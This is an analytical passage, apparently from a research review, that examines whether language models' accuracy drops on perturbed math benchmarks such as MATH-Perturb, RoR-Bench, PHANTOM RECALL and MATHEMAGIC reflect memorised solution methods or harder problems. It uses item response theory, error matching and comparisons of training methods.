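The sorting also exaggerates the contrast, because a model gets two chances to solve an easier version and only one to solve the hard variant. A model with a 50% chance of solving any version of any problem would have 37.5% of its triples in Case IV and 12.5% in Case III, a ratio of three to one, even though the hard edits did not affect its accuracy.

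We can use the published counts to bound the size of this effect. o1-mini solved exactly one of the two easier versions in 20 triples and both in 254, so at least 36 of its 56 Case IV failures, a majority, must come from triples in which it solved both. For GPT-4o, the same argument gives at least 59 out of 113.

Case III is small for every model, ranging from one triple for o1-mini to 25 for Claude 3 Opus. Huang and colleagues inspected these triples and concluded that the annotators' judgements of difficulty differ from what is difficult for the models. Chance must also contribute, since a model that answers each version once will sometimes fail two problems it usually solves.

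### Training problems and test problems again

Comparing the training and test splits of MATH gave the clearest evidence of memorised answers, because models such as MetaMath-13B lost accuracy only on the training problems, which they could openly train on. The hard variants don't show this pattern. o1-mini's accuracy fell by 14.6 points from the originals to the hard variants on training problems and by 17.4 points on test problems. The 2.8-point difference is within the margin of error, which is about 11 points if we treat the four scores as independent.

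The mean drops across all 18 models, in percentage points, are similar for the two splits once the answers have changed.

| Mean drop | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original to simple | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Simple to hard | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Original to hard | 21.0 | 18.2 |

The drop on hard variants therefore does not depend on a model having trained on the particular problem the annotators edited. The drop is still consistent with method memorisation, because a model that learned to split whole numbers into even and odd from thousands of training problems could just as easily misapply that method to an altered test problem. It may also have seen the original test problem.

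Memorised methods and the greater difficulty of the perturbed problems would each cause similar drops on the two splits, so comparing the splits doesn't distinguish between them. The comparison works well for detecting memorised answers because each answer belongs to a particular problem, whereas a method applies to many.

### More attempts and longer working

One attempt per problem is a rough measure, since a model's answers to the same problem vary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved the hard round-table variant in 10 of 20 trials.

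Majority voting better reflects what a model usually answers. In *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took the most common of seven answers to each variant. Huang and colleagues also reported results for two of the same models, so we can compare the scores.

| Model | Simple: single answer | Simple: vote of seven | Hard: single answer | Hard: vote of seven |
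|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 59.5 | 27.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.5 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |

Voting seems to help on both kinds of variant, but the gap grew from 24 to 26 points for Qwen and from 22 to 25 for Llama. The two teams ran the models separately, so prompts and sampling settings may explain some of the difference.

Qwen solved 94 hard variants by voting, compared with 76 on single attempts, so some of its failures were apparently unstable errors that other attempts outvoted. Voting would repeat the mistake if a model's most common answer to a hard variant came from the old method. The 185 variants Qwen still failed could include both some where it kept using a firmly memorised method and some that were too difficult for it.

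Longer reasoning may help more than voting. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash as an ordinary model and as a "Thinking" version, which reasons at length before answering. The Thinking version scored 8 points higher on the simple variants and 11 points higher on the hard ones. The two versions may differ in other ways, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that open base models, which have no special training for reasoning, solve nearly all of MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME at least once in 1,024 tries. A few of those successes may be lucky guesses, since only the final answer is marked and AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. They did not test the hard variants, but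 those variants are supposed to require choosing the right method.

### Later models

In their paper, Huang and colleagues tested only models released by December 2024. They have since added reasoning models from early 2025 to their leaderboard, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could use up to 56,000 tokens for its reasoning. Other researchers have published scores for a few more models, but there appears to be no public MATH-Perturb score for a leading model of late 2026, so the figures above are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

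*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2, two large open models from 2025, solved 77.8% and 76.3% of the hard variants. These scores are close to o1-mini's 78.5%. The two models scored 95.2% and 94.2% on MATH-500, and the paper concludes from the contrast that high scores on the standard benchmark do not carry over reliably.

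The gap of 17 or 18 points between MATH-500 and the hard variants combines the effect of the edits with the effect of starting from harder problems, because MATH-500 contains problems from all five levels of difficulty and the hard variants come only from level 5. Scores on the 279 originals, or on the simple variants, would have been a better baseline. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) points out that Huang and colleagues did not explicitly release the originals with the variants. Researchers who want them have to find them in MATH.

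Small models have caught up quickly. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Seirênes* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, scored 93.9% on the simple variants and 73.9% on the hard ones. Llama-3.1-8B, which is twice as large and a year older, scored 31.5% and 10.0%. Qwen's gap between simple and hard variants was still 20 points, larger than o1-mini's.

Several percentages in *Seirênes* do not match a whole number of problems out of 279, but they could all come from four attempts at each of 115 problems. MATH-Perturb has 115 triples from the test split, so the scores may cover only those. On that split, o1-mini scored 97.4% on the simple variants and 77.4% on the hard ones, about 3.5 points ahead of Qwen3-4B on each.

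The closest results for stronger models come from *RIDE*, which used a different set of problems. It tested 23 models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, on automatically rewritten AMC and AIME contest questions, and most did noticeably worse on the rewrites. Some of the percentages are based on very few problems. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a relative drop of 80% on the AIME questions because it solved 5 of 30 originals and 1 of 30 rewrites. The rewrites can't substitute for hard variants because nobody sorted them by solution method.

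### Does training close the gap?

If models do worse on hard variants because they apply methods without checking them, training that breaks this habit should raise hard scores more than simple ones. Researchers have used MATH-Perturb to evaluate several training methods, mostly on small open models. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training. A positive number in the last column means the gap between simple and hard variants grew.

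| Model | Training | Simple | Hard | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | GRPO | 33.7 → 38.4 | 12.2 → 11.8 | +5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | STAT-Sel, then GRPO | 33.7 → 42.7 | 12.2 → 17.6 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 43.7 → 49.8 | 24.0 → 25.8 | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | STAT-Sel, then GRPO | 43.7 → 48.7 | 24.0 → 30.1 | −1.1 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | RULES | 72.0 → 72.8 | 53.0 → 56.3 | −2.5 |
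| OLMo-2-7B | RULES | 18.6 → 23.3 | 8.6 → 10.4 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RULES | 59.5 → 62.4 | 33.7 → 35.1 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RULES | 38.7 → 36.9 | 13.3 → 12.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Seirênes | 93.9 → 97.4 | 73.9 → 79.1 | −1.7 |

In eight of the nine rows, the two scores moved in the same direction, and no method clearly closed the gap. The changes in the gap are small compared with the variation expected by chance. For Llama-3.2-3B after GRPO, the gap changed by 5.1 points, with a margin of error of almost 10 points if the scores are treated as independent, though a paired analysis would narrow that margin.

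GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to the MATH training problems, which include the originals of 164 of the 279 triples. Llama-3.2-3B then solved 13 more simple variants and one fewer hard variant. We would expect this if the model had become better at the published methods but no better at judging when to use them.

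Huang and colleagues suggested that simple fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would make models worse on hard variants. There is little evidence that it does. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on the MATH solutions without reinforcement learning, Llama's score on hard variants did not change and Qwen's fell by 0.7 points, or two problems. Both models' scores on simple variants also fell slightly.

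STAT, a method developed by He and colleagues, uses GPT-4o-mini to examine a model's attempts at difficult problems and list the skills the model failed to use. One version, STAT-Sel, then gives more weight to training problems that need those skills. Training with STAT-Sel and then GRPO raised the number of hard variants that Llama-3.2-3B solved from 34 to 49. The missing skills were often basic ones, such as elementary algebra, so some of the failures of small models on hard variants may come from weak basic skills rather than from reusing the original problem's method.

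RULES, Xu and colleagues' method, is a more direct test because it trains models to check conditions. The model reads a mathematical statement and a lemma (an established result that might help to prove it). It first judges whether the lemma's conditions hold and then whether its conclusion would be useful. If either judgement is wrong, the training can penalise that part of the answer specifically. The training data include statements with small edits that make a familiar lemma inapplicable, much as a hard perturbation makes a solution method inapplicable.

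On a separate test with edited statements, DeepMath-1.5B improved from 24% to 47%. But it solved only nine more hard variants of MATH problems, the largest gain among the four models. Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the edited statements. It scored 19.1% on the lemma test, compared with 87.8% for the version trained with the full method. On the hard variants, the two versions scored 34.4% and 35.1%, a difference of two problems.

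A model that is far better at rejecting unsuitable lemmas is thus hardly any better at solving hard variants. One reason may be that the lemma test rewards excessive caution, since a model can score well by rejecting nearly everything if every lemma in the test is inapplicable. A model may also check conditions when asked to but not while solving a problem. Even when it notices that a method no longer works, it still has to find one that does. The hard score may therefore depend heavily on general mathematical ability, and may not reflect a successful check.

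Seirênes uses misleading advice instead of edited problems. A single model writes plausible but misleading hints, then learns to solve the problem despite them. After this training, Qwen3-4B gained 5.2 points on the hard variants and 3.5 on the simple ones. The gap between the two scores shrank partly because the simple score had little room to rise. The model eliminated more than half of its errors on simple variants but only a fifth of those on hard ones.

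Three rival methods that train with helpful hints or corrections had mixed results on the same model. SAGE and InT raised its score on hard perturbations by 2.4 and 2.2 points, respectively, while Scaf-GRPO lowered it by 2.2 points and left the score on simple perturbations unchanged.

### An ageing test set

The variants have been public since February 2025, so models trained on newer web data may have seen them together with their answers. The changed-answer rule does not protect against this. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 all came out later in 2025.

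A newer model's high score on the hard variants is therefore ambiguous, but a large gap between its simple and hard scores is still informative. Training data that includes one set probably includes the other, and a model that had memorised both would do well on both. Qwen3-4B's 20-point gap suggests that it had not memorised most of the hard answers, though it could have memorised some.

The gains from Seirênes are also unlikely to come only from exposure to the variants. Training raised the model's score from 56.8% to 70.8% on the 2026 AIME, a contest held after the base model was released.

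Researchers can make a test less reliable without training on its answers. He et al. have already adapted their training to the hard variants, although they did not change the pool of training problems. If others choose between training methods by comparing scores on the same 279 problems, they will tend to favour methods that happen to suit those problems.

Scores on the simple variants also have little room left to rise. If the *Seirênes* scores do cover 115 problems, a score of 97.4% leaves an average of three unsolved, and one of those could be due to an error in the answer key. With scores this high, the gap between the simple and hard variants mostly reflects errors on the hard ones, and the simple set can no longer distinguish between strong models.

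The sentence-completion test that exposed memorised MATH problems could be adapted to check whether a model has seen the perturbed variants. Given the opening of the round-table problem, a model that knows only the original might continue with the original question. A model that regularly added that the three people present "in a specific order" would probably have seen the hard variant. Another check, which takes more work, is to write new simple and hard variants of the same originals, keep them private and compare scores on the old and new sets. If the two sets were equally difficult, a model that did much better on the old one would probably have trained on it.

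## Ruling out other explanations of a drop

Huang and colleagues intended the hard variants in MATH-Perturb to require harder skills as well as a new method, so a solver of limited ability would score lower on them even if it checked every method before using it. They interpret the drop in scores in one passage as a sign that models are biased towards familiar patterns of reasoning, and in another as a sign that the hard variants are more difficult.

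### One score, two unknowns

Suppose a model falls back on the old method, without checking it, in a share m of the hard variants, and gets all of these wrong. Of the rest it solves a share s, which depends on its ability and on how difficult the variants are. Its score on the hard variants is then

h = (1 − m) × s.

A model may fail a hard variant because it misapplies an old method or because the variant is more difficult, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributes. o1-mini solved 95.0% of the simple variants and 78.5% of the hard ones. If the hard variants are no more difficult than the simple ones, o1-mini misapplied an old method on 17% of them. If it always checked its methods, the whole drop comes from added difficulty. Any rate between zero and 17% fits the scores equally well. The relative drop from simple to hard variants is therefore an upper limit on how often a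 model misapplies an old method, assuming that the hard variants are at least as difficult as the simple ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the limit is 68%.

To separate the two causes, a researcher has to vary the method and the difficulty independently. The round-table problem is to find the probability that three randomly chosen people sit next to each other, and four versions of it show the possible combinations.

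| | Easy | More difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Old method works | Eleven people at the table (1/15) | 347 people at the table (1/19,895) |
| Old method fails | Three people at the table (1) | Ten people, with the second presenter between the other two (1/36) |

MATH-Perturb compares problems like the one at the top left with problems like the one at the bottom right, so the method and the difficulty change together. The problem at the bottom left, with three people at the table, is the most useful for detecting method memorisation, because a model that solves the original but fails this one is very unlikely to have found the mathematics too difficult.

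### Possible controls

One control is to write fresh problems that are as difficult as the hard variants but do not resemble any well-known problem. If a model solved 50% of the fresh problems and 39% of the hard variants, the 11-point difference would be due to the variants' resemblance to well-known problems. Zhang and colleagues matched difficulty for GSM1k, their set of new grade-school problems, by checking how many problems people could solve in 15 minutes. But they wrote GSM1k to resemble GSM8K, so their comparison of the two sets tests for memorised answers rather than the effect of resemblance. Difficulty is also harder to match for contest problems, because they take longer and fewer people can solve them.

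Another control is to have people attempt all three sets. If strong students also lost 16 points between the simple and hard variants, o1-mini's drop of the same size would need no special explanation. Huang and colleagues report scores only for models. Hendrycks and colleagues had six people try 20 MATH problems, but no variants.

Human scores would need careful interpretation because people also memorise methods. A better experiment would give half the students the original problems and solutions to study beforehand. Both groups would attempt equally difficult variants. If the students who had studied the originals did worse, familiarity would be the likely cause.

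The same experiment is possible with two copies of one model. He et al. came close when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on the MATH training problems and compared its scores before and after, but a full test would also need a copy trained for just as long on unrelated problems.

The last control changes the method needed to solve the problem while keeping the new problem easy. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a benchmark built largely this way. Its results are the strongest evidence in this section that difficulty cannot explain every drop.

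### Item response theory

Exam designers have a standard way to put a number on difficulty. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together, from a record of who answered what correctly. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, a candidate of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability

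1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d))).

A candidate whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the candidate's ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

The Rasch model shows how far difficulty alone could go towards explaining the MATH-Perturb results. Suppose that no model ever misapplies a memorised method, and that the hard variants are simply one unit more difficult than the simple ones. The third column of the table gives the hard scores that would follow. (This calculation does not come from Huang and colleagues. All figures are percentages.)

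| Model | Simple | Hard, predicted | Hard, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 95.0 | 87.4 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.0 | 78.9 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 37.5 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.4 | 34.1 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 28.2 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.5 | 14.5 | 10.0 |

The prediction is within 6 points for 17 of the 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested. It is off by 9 points for o1-mini, just outside the margin of error.

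A drop of 13 to 24 points is therefore about what we would see if the models did not misapply memorised methods and the problems were moderately harder. This does not prove that difficulty caused the drops. One unit is just the figure that fits, and the calculation treats all the problems in a set as equally difficult. Memorised methods would also produce this pattern if they misled every model to a similar degree.

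### What RIDE's difficulty estimates measure

*RIDE* uses the Rasch model to make contest questions harder. The test-takers were 35 language models instead of students, and they answered 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of difficult maths problems. Estimated ability was −0.14 for GPT-4o and 2.81 for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The Rasch model gives GPT-4o a 47% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, and QwQ-32B a 94% chance. The developers added 400 simulated candidates to make the estimates more stable.

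A newly rewritten question has no record of right and wrong answers, so the developers trained a small neural network to predict which of two questions is harder. It scored 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. These fairly rough predictions supplied half of the reward used to train the rewriting model, RIDE-8B.

*RIDE* reports an average drop of 21.73% relative to each model's starting score. The 23 models in its main results lost an average of 9.4 percentage points on the 30 AIME questions and 8.8 points on the 40 AMC questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score did not drop on either set.

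We cannot tell from these drops whether models failed because the questions were harder or because they relied on memorised methods. The training rewarded RIDE-8B for making questions more difficult, so lower scores are expected. The difficulty estimates also mix the two causes. If most of the 35 models fell for the same trap in an easy question, the Rasch model would rate that question very difficult. The developers acknowledge that their measure describes what is difficult for models, not for people. Item response theory would help more if the estimates came from solvers who had never seen the original problems.

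The developers tried to separate a model's fragility from the difficulty of the questions. They picked out rewrites that changed only the wording, the numbers or the irrelevant details, and assumed that these were no harder for people. Models still did worse on them. McNemar's test, which compares paired results, gave a p-value of about 2 × 10^−11, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the p-value is probably too small because several models answered the same few questions. The test does not show why the models did worse, and the p-value would be just as low if new numbers or extra details had made the questions harder.

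They also argue that if difficulty were the cause, the drop should vary a lot between easy, medium and hard questions. The measured drops were 11.4, 12.9 and 18.8 points. The Rasch model does not support this argument. If every rewrite were 0.6 units more difficult than its original, the model would predict drops of 11.3, 14.1 and 14.7 points, close to what they found.

Even if the argument had worked, it would not have applied to hard perturbations. Most changes to wording or numbers leave the solution method intact, so a drop in accuracy on these rewrites shows sensitivity to surface details.

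### Two cars that never meet

In one RoR-Bench problem, two cars set off at the same time from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The solver has to find when they meet. The distance between them shrinks by 130 km every hour, so the answer is 300/130, or about 2.3 hours. In the variant, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet and the solver doesn't need to do any arithmetic.

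Seventeen annotators collected the originals from the internet, mostly from blogs about brain-teasers and sets of reasoning puzzles for children, then edited each one under three rules:

- The variant must need a completely different idea for its solution, so changing only the numbers is not enough.
- It must have just one reasonable answer.
- The wording should change as little as possible.

At least one of six moderators then checked each pair. The resulting set has 158 pairs of text problems (78 mathematical and 80 testing other kinds of reasoning) and 57 pairs based on images. No text problem is longer than 200 characters.

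These rules are close to those for a hard perturbation in MATH-Perturb, but the variant does not have to require harder skills. Yan and colleagues tested 23 models on the text problems, two of them both with and without long reasoning, and averaged the scores of five answers to each problem. The last two columns of the table give scores when the prompt also states that the problem's wording is correct.

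| Model | Original | Variant | Original, with guarantee | Variant, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 86.1 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 86.2 | 41.0 |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86.1 | 19.4 | 86.6 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 20.9 | 44.4 | 31.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 79.0 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 13.2 | 36.2 | 13.5 |

Scores fell by an average of 52.0 points from originals to variants. The drop for o1 was 56 points, more than three times o1-mini's drop on the hard variants in MATH-Perturb. The annotators looked for originals that leading models could already solve, which may have raised the starting scores a little, but not by enough to explain a drop this large.

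Careless slips are not the main cause either, since o1 failed all five attempts on 57% of the variants. Long reasoning made little difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.1% with it and 26.8% without it.

The difficulty of the mathematics seems unlikely to explain these results. In another boat problem from the paper, a boat that does 15 km/h in still water spends 8 hours going downstream from A to B in a 3 km/h current, and the solver has to find how long the return trip takes. In the original, the boat sails downstream at 18 km/h and covers 144 km, so the return at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. In the variant, it drifts downstream at 3 km/h and covers only 24 km, so the return takes 2 hours. The variant needs no more calculation than the original, but o1 still answered 12.

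However, a variant that is easy to calculate can still be misleading. RoR-Bench draws on brain-teasers, which Yan and colleagues concede often trick people too. They give no human scores, so we do not know how many people would also overlook the word "drifts". If many did, the variants would count as difficult under item response theory. But the difficulty would lie in noticing the change, which is what a test of method memorisation is meant to measure.

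### Could the model have assumed a typing error?

People who ask when two cars will meet usually mean cars that are approaching each other. A model might detect the odd wording, treat it as a mistake and answer the question the user seems to have meant. That would be sensible behaviour for an assistant, but it would produce the same wrong answers as a memorised method.

Yan and colleagues tested this by assuring the model, in an instruction before each problem, that the problem was correct and telling it to follow the literal meaning. The average drop shrank only from 52.0 points to 46.9 when variants with the instruction were compared to originals without it. With the instruction on both sets, the drop is about 44 points, because scores on the originals also fell by 3 points on average.

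The effect varied widely between models. For o1, the drop shrank from 56 to 45 points, so mistaken charity might explain about a fifth of the original drop. DeepSeek-R1 improved by less than 4 points on the variants, and Hunyuan Turbo-S got slightly worse.

Some models also became too literal. Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. The model declined to answer one of them, about whether a coin game was fair, because the problem did not define "fair".

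The instruction may not have stopped the habit completely, because training to read users' questions charitably could outweigh one sentence in a prompt. The boat problem hints at this. In English, o1 missed the change when the boat was described as "floating" or "drifting" alone, but not when the problem used both words. The second word might have made the first look less like a mistake, or it might just have made the change more noticeable.

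A model can point out a suspected typing error and answer both versions. In its published answer to the boat problem, o1 mentioned no mistake in the wording and immediately added the two speeds. This fits an overlooked word better than a deliberate correction, though a model's written explanation may omit part of what led to its answer.

### Unsolvable problems, a model as judge, and one language

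Of the 158 text variants, 32 have no solution. Like the GSM-Plus question with a missing number, they are neither simple nor hard perturbations. Models did especially badly on these variants, with o1 recognising 13.8% of them as unsolvable and DeepSeek-R1 only 3.1%. The guarantee that the problem is correct is also confusing here, since it could suggest that the problem has an answer.

We can exclude the unsolvable variants using the published scores. On the other 126 variants, o1 scored 34.0% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 27.6%. Even if both models had solved all 32 originals of the unsolvable variants, they would have needed at least 82% on the remaining originals to reach their published averages. The drop on solvable variants is therefore at least 48 points for o1 and 55 for DeepSeek-R1, so the unsolvable variants don't explain most of the overall drop.

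Yan and colleagues also used GPT-4o, one of the models under test, to mark each response as right or wrong, because many answers are sentences, such as "they will never meet", which a program can't compare with a stored answer. They had to tell it firmly not to question the stored answers, because otherwise it tended to object to the problem itself.

If a response gave the usual answer but added that the cars would never meet as the problem was worded, a strict judge might mark it right or wrong. Such marking errors would affect the variants more than the originals. They are unlikely to account for a 50-point drop, but having people mark a sample of responses would have shown whether they did.

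All the problems are in Chinese, which Yan and colleagues note may favour models from Chinese companies. Some of those models did very well on the originals but no better than the others on the variants, Hunyuan Turbo-S for example. The evidence in English is limited to a few individual problems. GPT-4.5's response to one included the objection that two cars travelling "in the opposite directions" could be approaching each other, which is a fair reading. But o1 still gave a wrong answer when the English text put one car in the east driving east and the other in the west driving west.

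### Classic puzzles made trivial

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) edits 25 well-known logic puzzles to produce 149 variants, but it describes the edits in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, the variants preserve the structure of the reasoning and change only superficial details and the solution, which would make them simple perturbations. According to the introduction, the edits make each question "as trivial as possible", which usually means the old reasoning is no longer needed.

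The published examples mostly fit the second description. In a classic puzzle, the solver must measure 4 litres by pouring water between jugs. In one variant, a jug already holds 4 litres, so the correct number of pours is zero. An answer of one pour is wrong, and the difficulty of the problem can't explain the error.

OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The paper describes accuracy on the original puzzles as near-perfect. The reasoning model o3 had an advantage over GPT-4o, solving 48 variants that GPT-4o missed and missing only 3 that GPT-4o solved. Long reasoning had hardly helped in RoR-Bench, but the two studies used different puzzles and mostly different models.

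Some of the stored answers are disputable. In one variant, three ants at the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the task is to find the probability that two of them collide. The stored answer is 0, because all the ants walk the same way. Several models answered 3/4, the solution to the familiar puzzle in which each ant chooses a direction at random. The typing-error explanation is most convincing here, because "randomly pick" makes little sense if there is only one direction to pick, and one model's output explicitly treated the phrase as a random choice between two directions.

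In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot day, in heavy rain, without getting any of its fur wet. The stored answer is that the dog is bald. The classic answer, that the river is frozen, fits badly with the hot day, but other solutions are possible besides a bald dog. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to narrow the choice of answers, in this case by asking which of the two explanations is more likely.

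Models' responses can be good evidence of recall even when the reference answer is disputed. In one puzzle, a condemned man has to choose between a room with a fireplace full of raging fires, a room of trained shooters and a room of lions that have not eaten for three days. The reference answer is the first room, presumably because the fire stays in the fireplace. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all chose the lions, saying the animals would be dead or too weak to attack. That makes sense in the classic puzzle, where the lions have not eaten for years, but after three days they would be hungry and dangerous.

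Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models not to use memorised solutions or assume a standard interpretation. The five open models they tested improved by 5 to 10 points, and the best reached 56.4%. As with the guarantee in RoR-Bench, the explicit warning helped but left many errors in place.

According to the abstract, models do significantly worse than people on the variants, but the paper contains no scores for people solving them. The human evaluators it describes were marking the models' work. The claim is plausible for the jug problem but less so for the one about the bald dog.

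### Changing the rules of arithmetic

Redefining a rule is another way to make old knowledge misleading without making the calculation much longer. The base-9 additions in *Reasoning or Reciting?* were an early example. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes short calculations from GSM8K solutions and changes them in nine ways. If "+" means multiplication, for example, 123 + 10 is 1,230. Other changes negate the result, add a constant to it, write it in another base or reverse the digits of every number. A program generates new problems for each test, so a model can't have stored the answers.

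The prompt says that mathematical notation has changed, which largely rules out the explanation that the model mistook the new notation for a typing error. It then either states the new rule or leaves the model to infer it from solved examples. GPT-5 scored 83.7% with the rule and no examples, 96.4% with the rule and 512 examples, and 87.2% with the 512 examples but no stated rule.

GPT-5's improvement from 83.7% to 96.4% with examples suggests that unclear instructions caused many of its errors. One hint says only that the place values of the digits "were reversed", but the solver must also reverse the digits of the result, which the examples make clear. A model that could not set aside ordinary arithmetic would probably have gained less from the examples.

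Ordinary arithmetic also gives the right answer to about 20% of the problems by coincidence. Swapping the digits 1 and 2 turns 123 + 10 into 213 + 20 = 233, and swapping them back in the result gives 133, which is also the ordinary sum. A score of 20% can therefore mean that a model has ignored the new rule entirely.

Difficulty still contributes to the drop. Qwen2.5-72B did well when it only had to negate a result or add a constant, but badly when it had to convert to another base. O'Brien and colleagues therefore sorted its wrong answers. Some matched ordinary arithmetic, which suggests the model had applied the old rule. Others matched neither rule, as we would expect from a failed attempt to apply the new one. For most kinds of change, more examples made the first type of error rarer and the second more common.

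The gap they found between two related models is harder to explain by difficulty. With 64 examples and no stated rule, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.7%, while the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 20.4%, about what a model would score by using ordinary arithmetic. If mathematical ability were all that mattered, the specialised model should have done at least as well. It may have been more likely to keep using ordinary arithmetic, or specialised training may have weakened its ability to learn from examples in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues did not test people, partly because it would be unreasonable to expect someone to read hundreds of worked examples first.

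In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to MATH. They replaced the main rule in each problem with a false one and told the model to use it. One problem changed the order of operations so that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. A version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on MATH by reinforcement learning scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. A 3-billion-parameter version fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

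Chen and colleagues changed only some of the ordinary problems, so the two scores are based on different selections of problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the altered problems. Three doctoral students checked 50 of them and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Faulty problems could therefore account for a few points of the 34-point drop, but not most of it.

Extra difficulty could account for more of the drop. The numbers in contest problems tend to work out neatly under the ordinary rules, and a false rule may spoil a convenient factorisation or leave an awkward fraction. Chen and colleagues describe a response in which the model ignored the new order of operations, and call it definitive evidence that the model matches patterns instead of reasoning. It is good evidence about that one response, but to extend the conclusion to the whole drop, they would need to count how many wrong answers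 match those given by the ordinary rules.

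## Tracing wrong answers back to the original problem

A model's wrong answers on hard variants, and the working that led to them, sometimes show how it went wrong, which a low score alone cannot. Huang and colleagues counted the wrong answers that would have been right for the original problem and read a sample of faulty solutions. They also tested the effect of including the original problem and its solution in the prompt.

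### Wrong answers that match the original

The annotators changed every answer, so a model that gives the original answer to a variant is wrong and may have been solving the original problem. The table shows how often models gave the original answer, with the percentage of errors this represents in brackets.

| Model | Simple: errors | Simple: matches | Hard: errors | Hard: matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
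| o1-mini | 14 | 0 (0%) | 60 | 9 (15%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 25 | 2 (8%) | 61 | 10 (16%) |
| GPT-4o | 106 | 4 (4%) | 169 | 14 (8%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 116 | 6 (5%) | 171 | 13 (8%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 135 | 6 (4%) | 203 | 10 (5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 191 | 13 (7%) | 251 | 18 (7%) |

The simple variants provide a rough baseline, since a wrong answer there that matches the original problem's answer must come from something other than the old method, such as a stored answer or coincidence. For the nine closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic taken together, matches rose from 4.3% of errors on simple variants to 9.4% on hard ones. For the nine open models, they hardly changed, from 4.6% to 5.0%. This suggests that the stronger, closed models sometimes solved the old problem by mistake, while the open models mostly failed in other ways.

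The baseline is imperfect. Most simple variants have new numbers, so a model that misreads one will usually get a new wrong answer. But some hard variants, such as the round-table problem, keep the original numbers, so a careless reading gives the original answer.

Hardly any of the matching responses were copies, so recited text explains very few of the errors. Huang and colleagues compared each response with the same model's response to the original problem, counting the character edits needed to turn one into the other. For o1-mini, even the closest pair needed edits equal to 56% of the length of the response to the original, and for Gemini 51%. They found identical responses for only one hard variant, attempted by Gemma 2 9B. Some small models came close to copying on simple variants, and one response from MAmmoTH2-8B differed by 0.2%.

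The count misses many errors that come from the original problem, such as answering 7 to the hard rounding variant by carrying over the old rule. It can also include coincidences, since answers to contest problems are often small whole numbers. Comparing each wrong answer with the original answer to a different problem in the set would give an estimate of how often matches occur by chance.

O'Brien and colleagues found in their test of altered arithmetic that even the strongest models gave the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave the ordinary answer most often when it had 32 examples, but that was also when it made the fewest formatting errors, so the count may have risen partly because more of its answers were readable.

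A wrong answer that matches the original problem's answer is harder to interpret when the new question contains that answer. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automatically reverses problems by hiding one number from the original, stating the original answer as a fact and asking for the hidden number. Models sometimes responded with the original answer, which the researchers describe as memorisation-like behaviour. But a model could have copied that answer from the question without having memorised the original problem.

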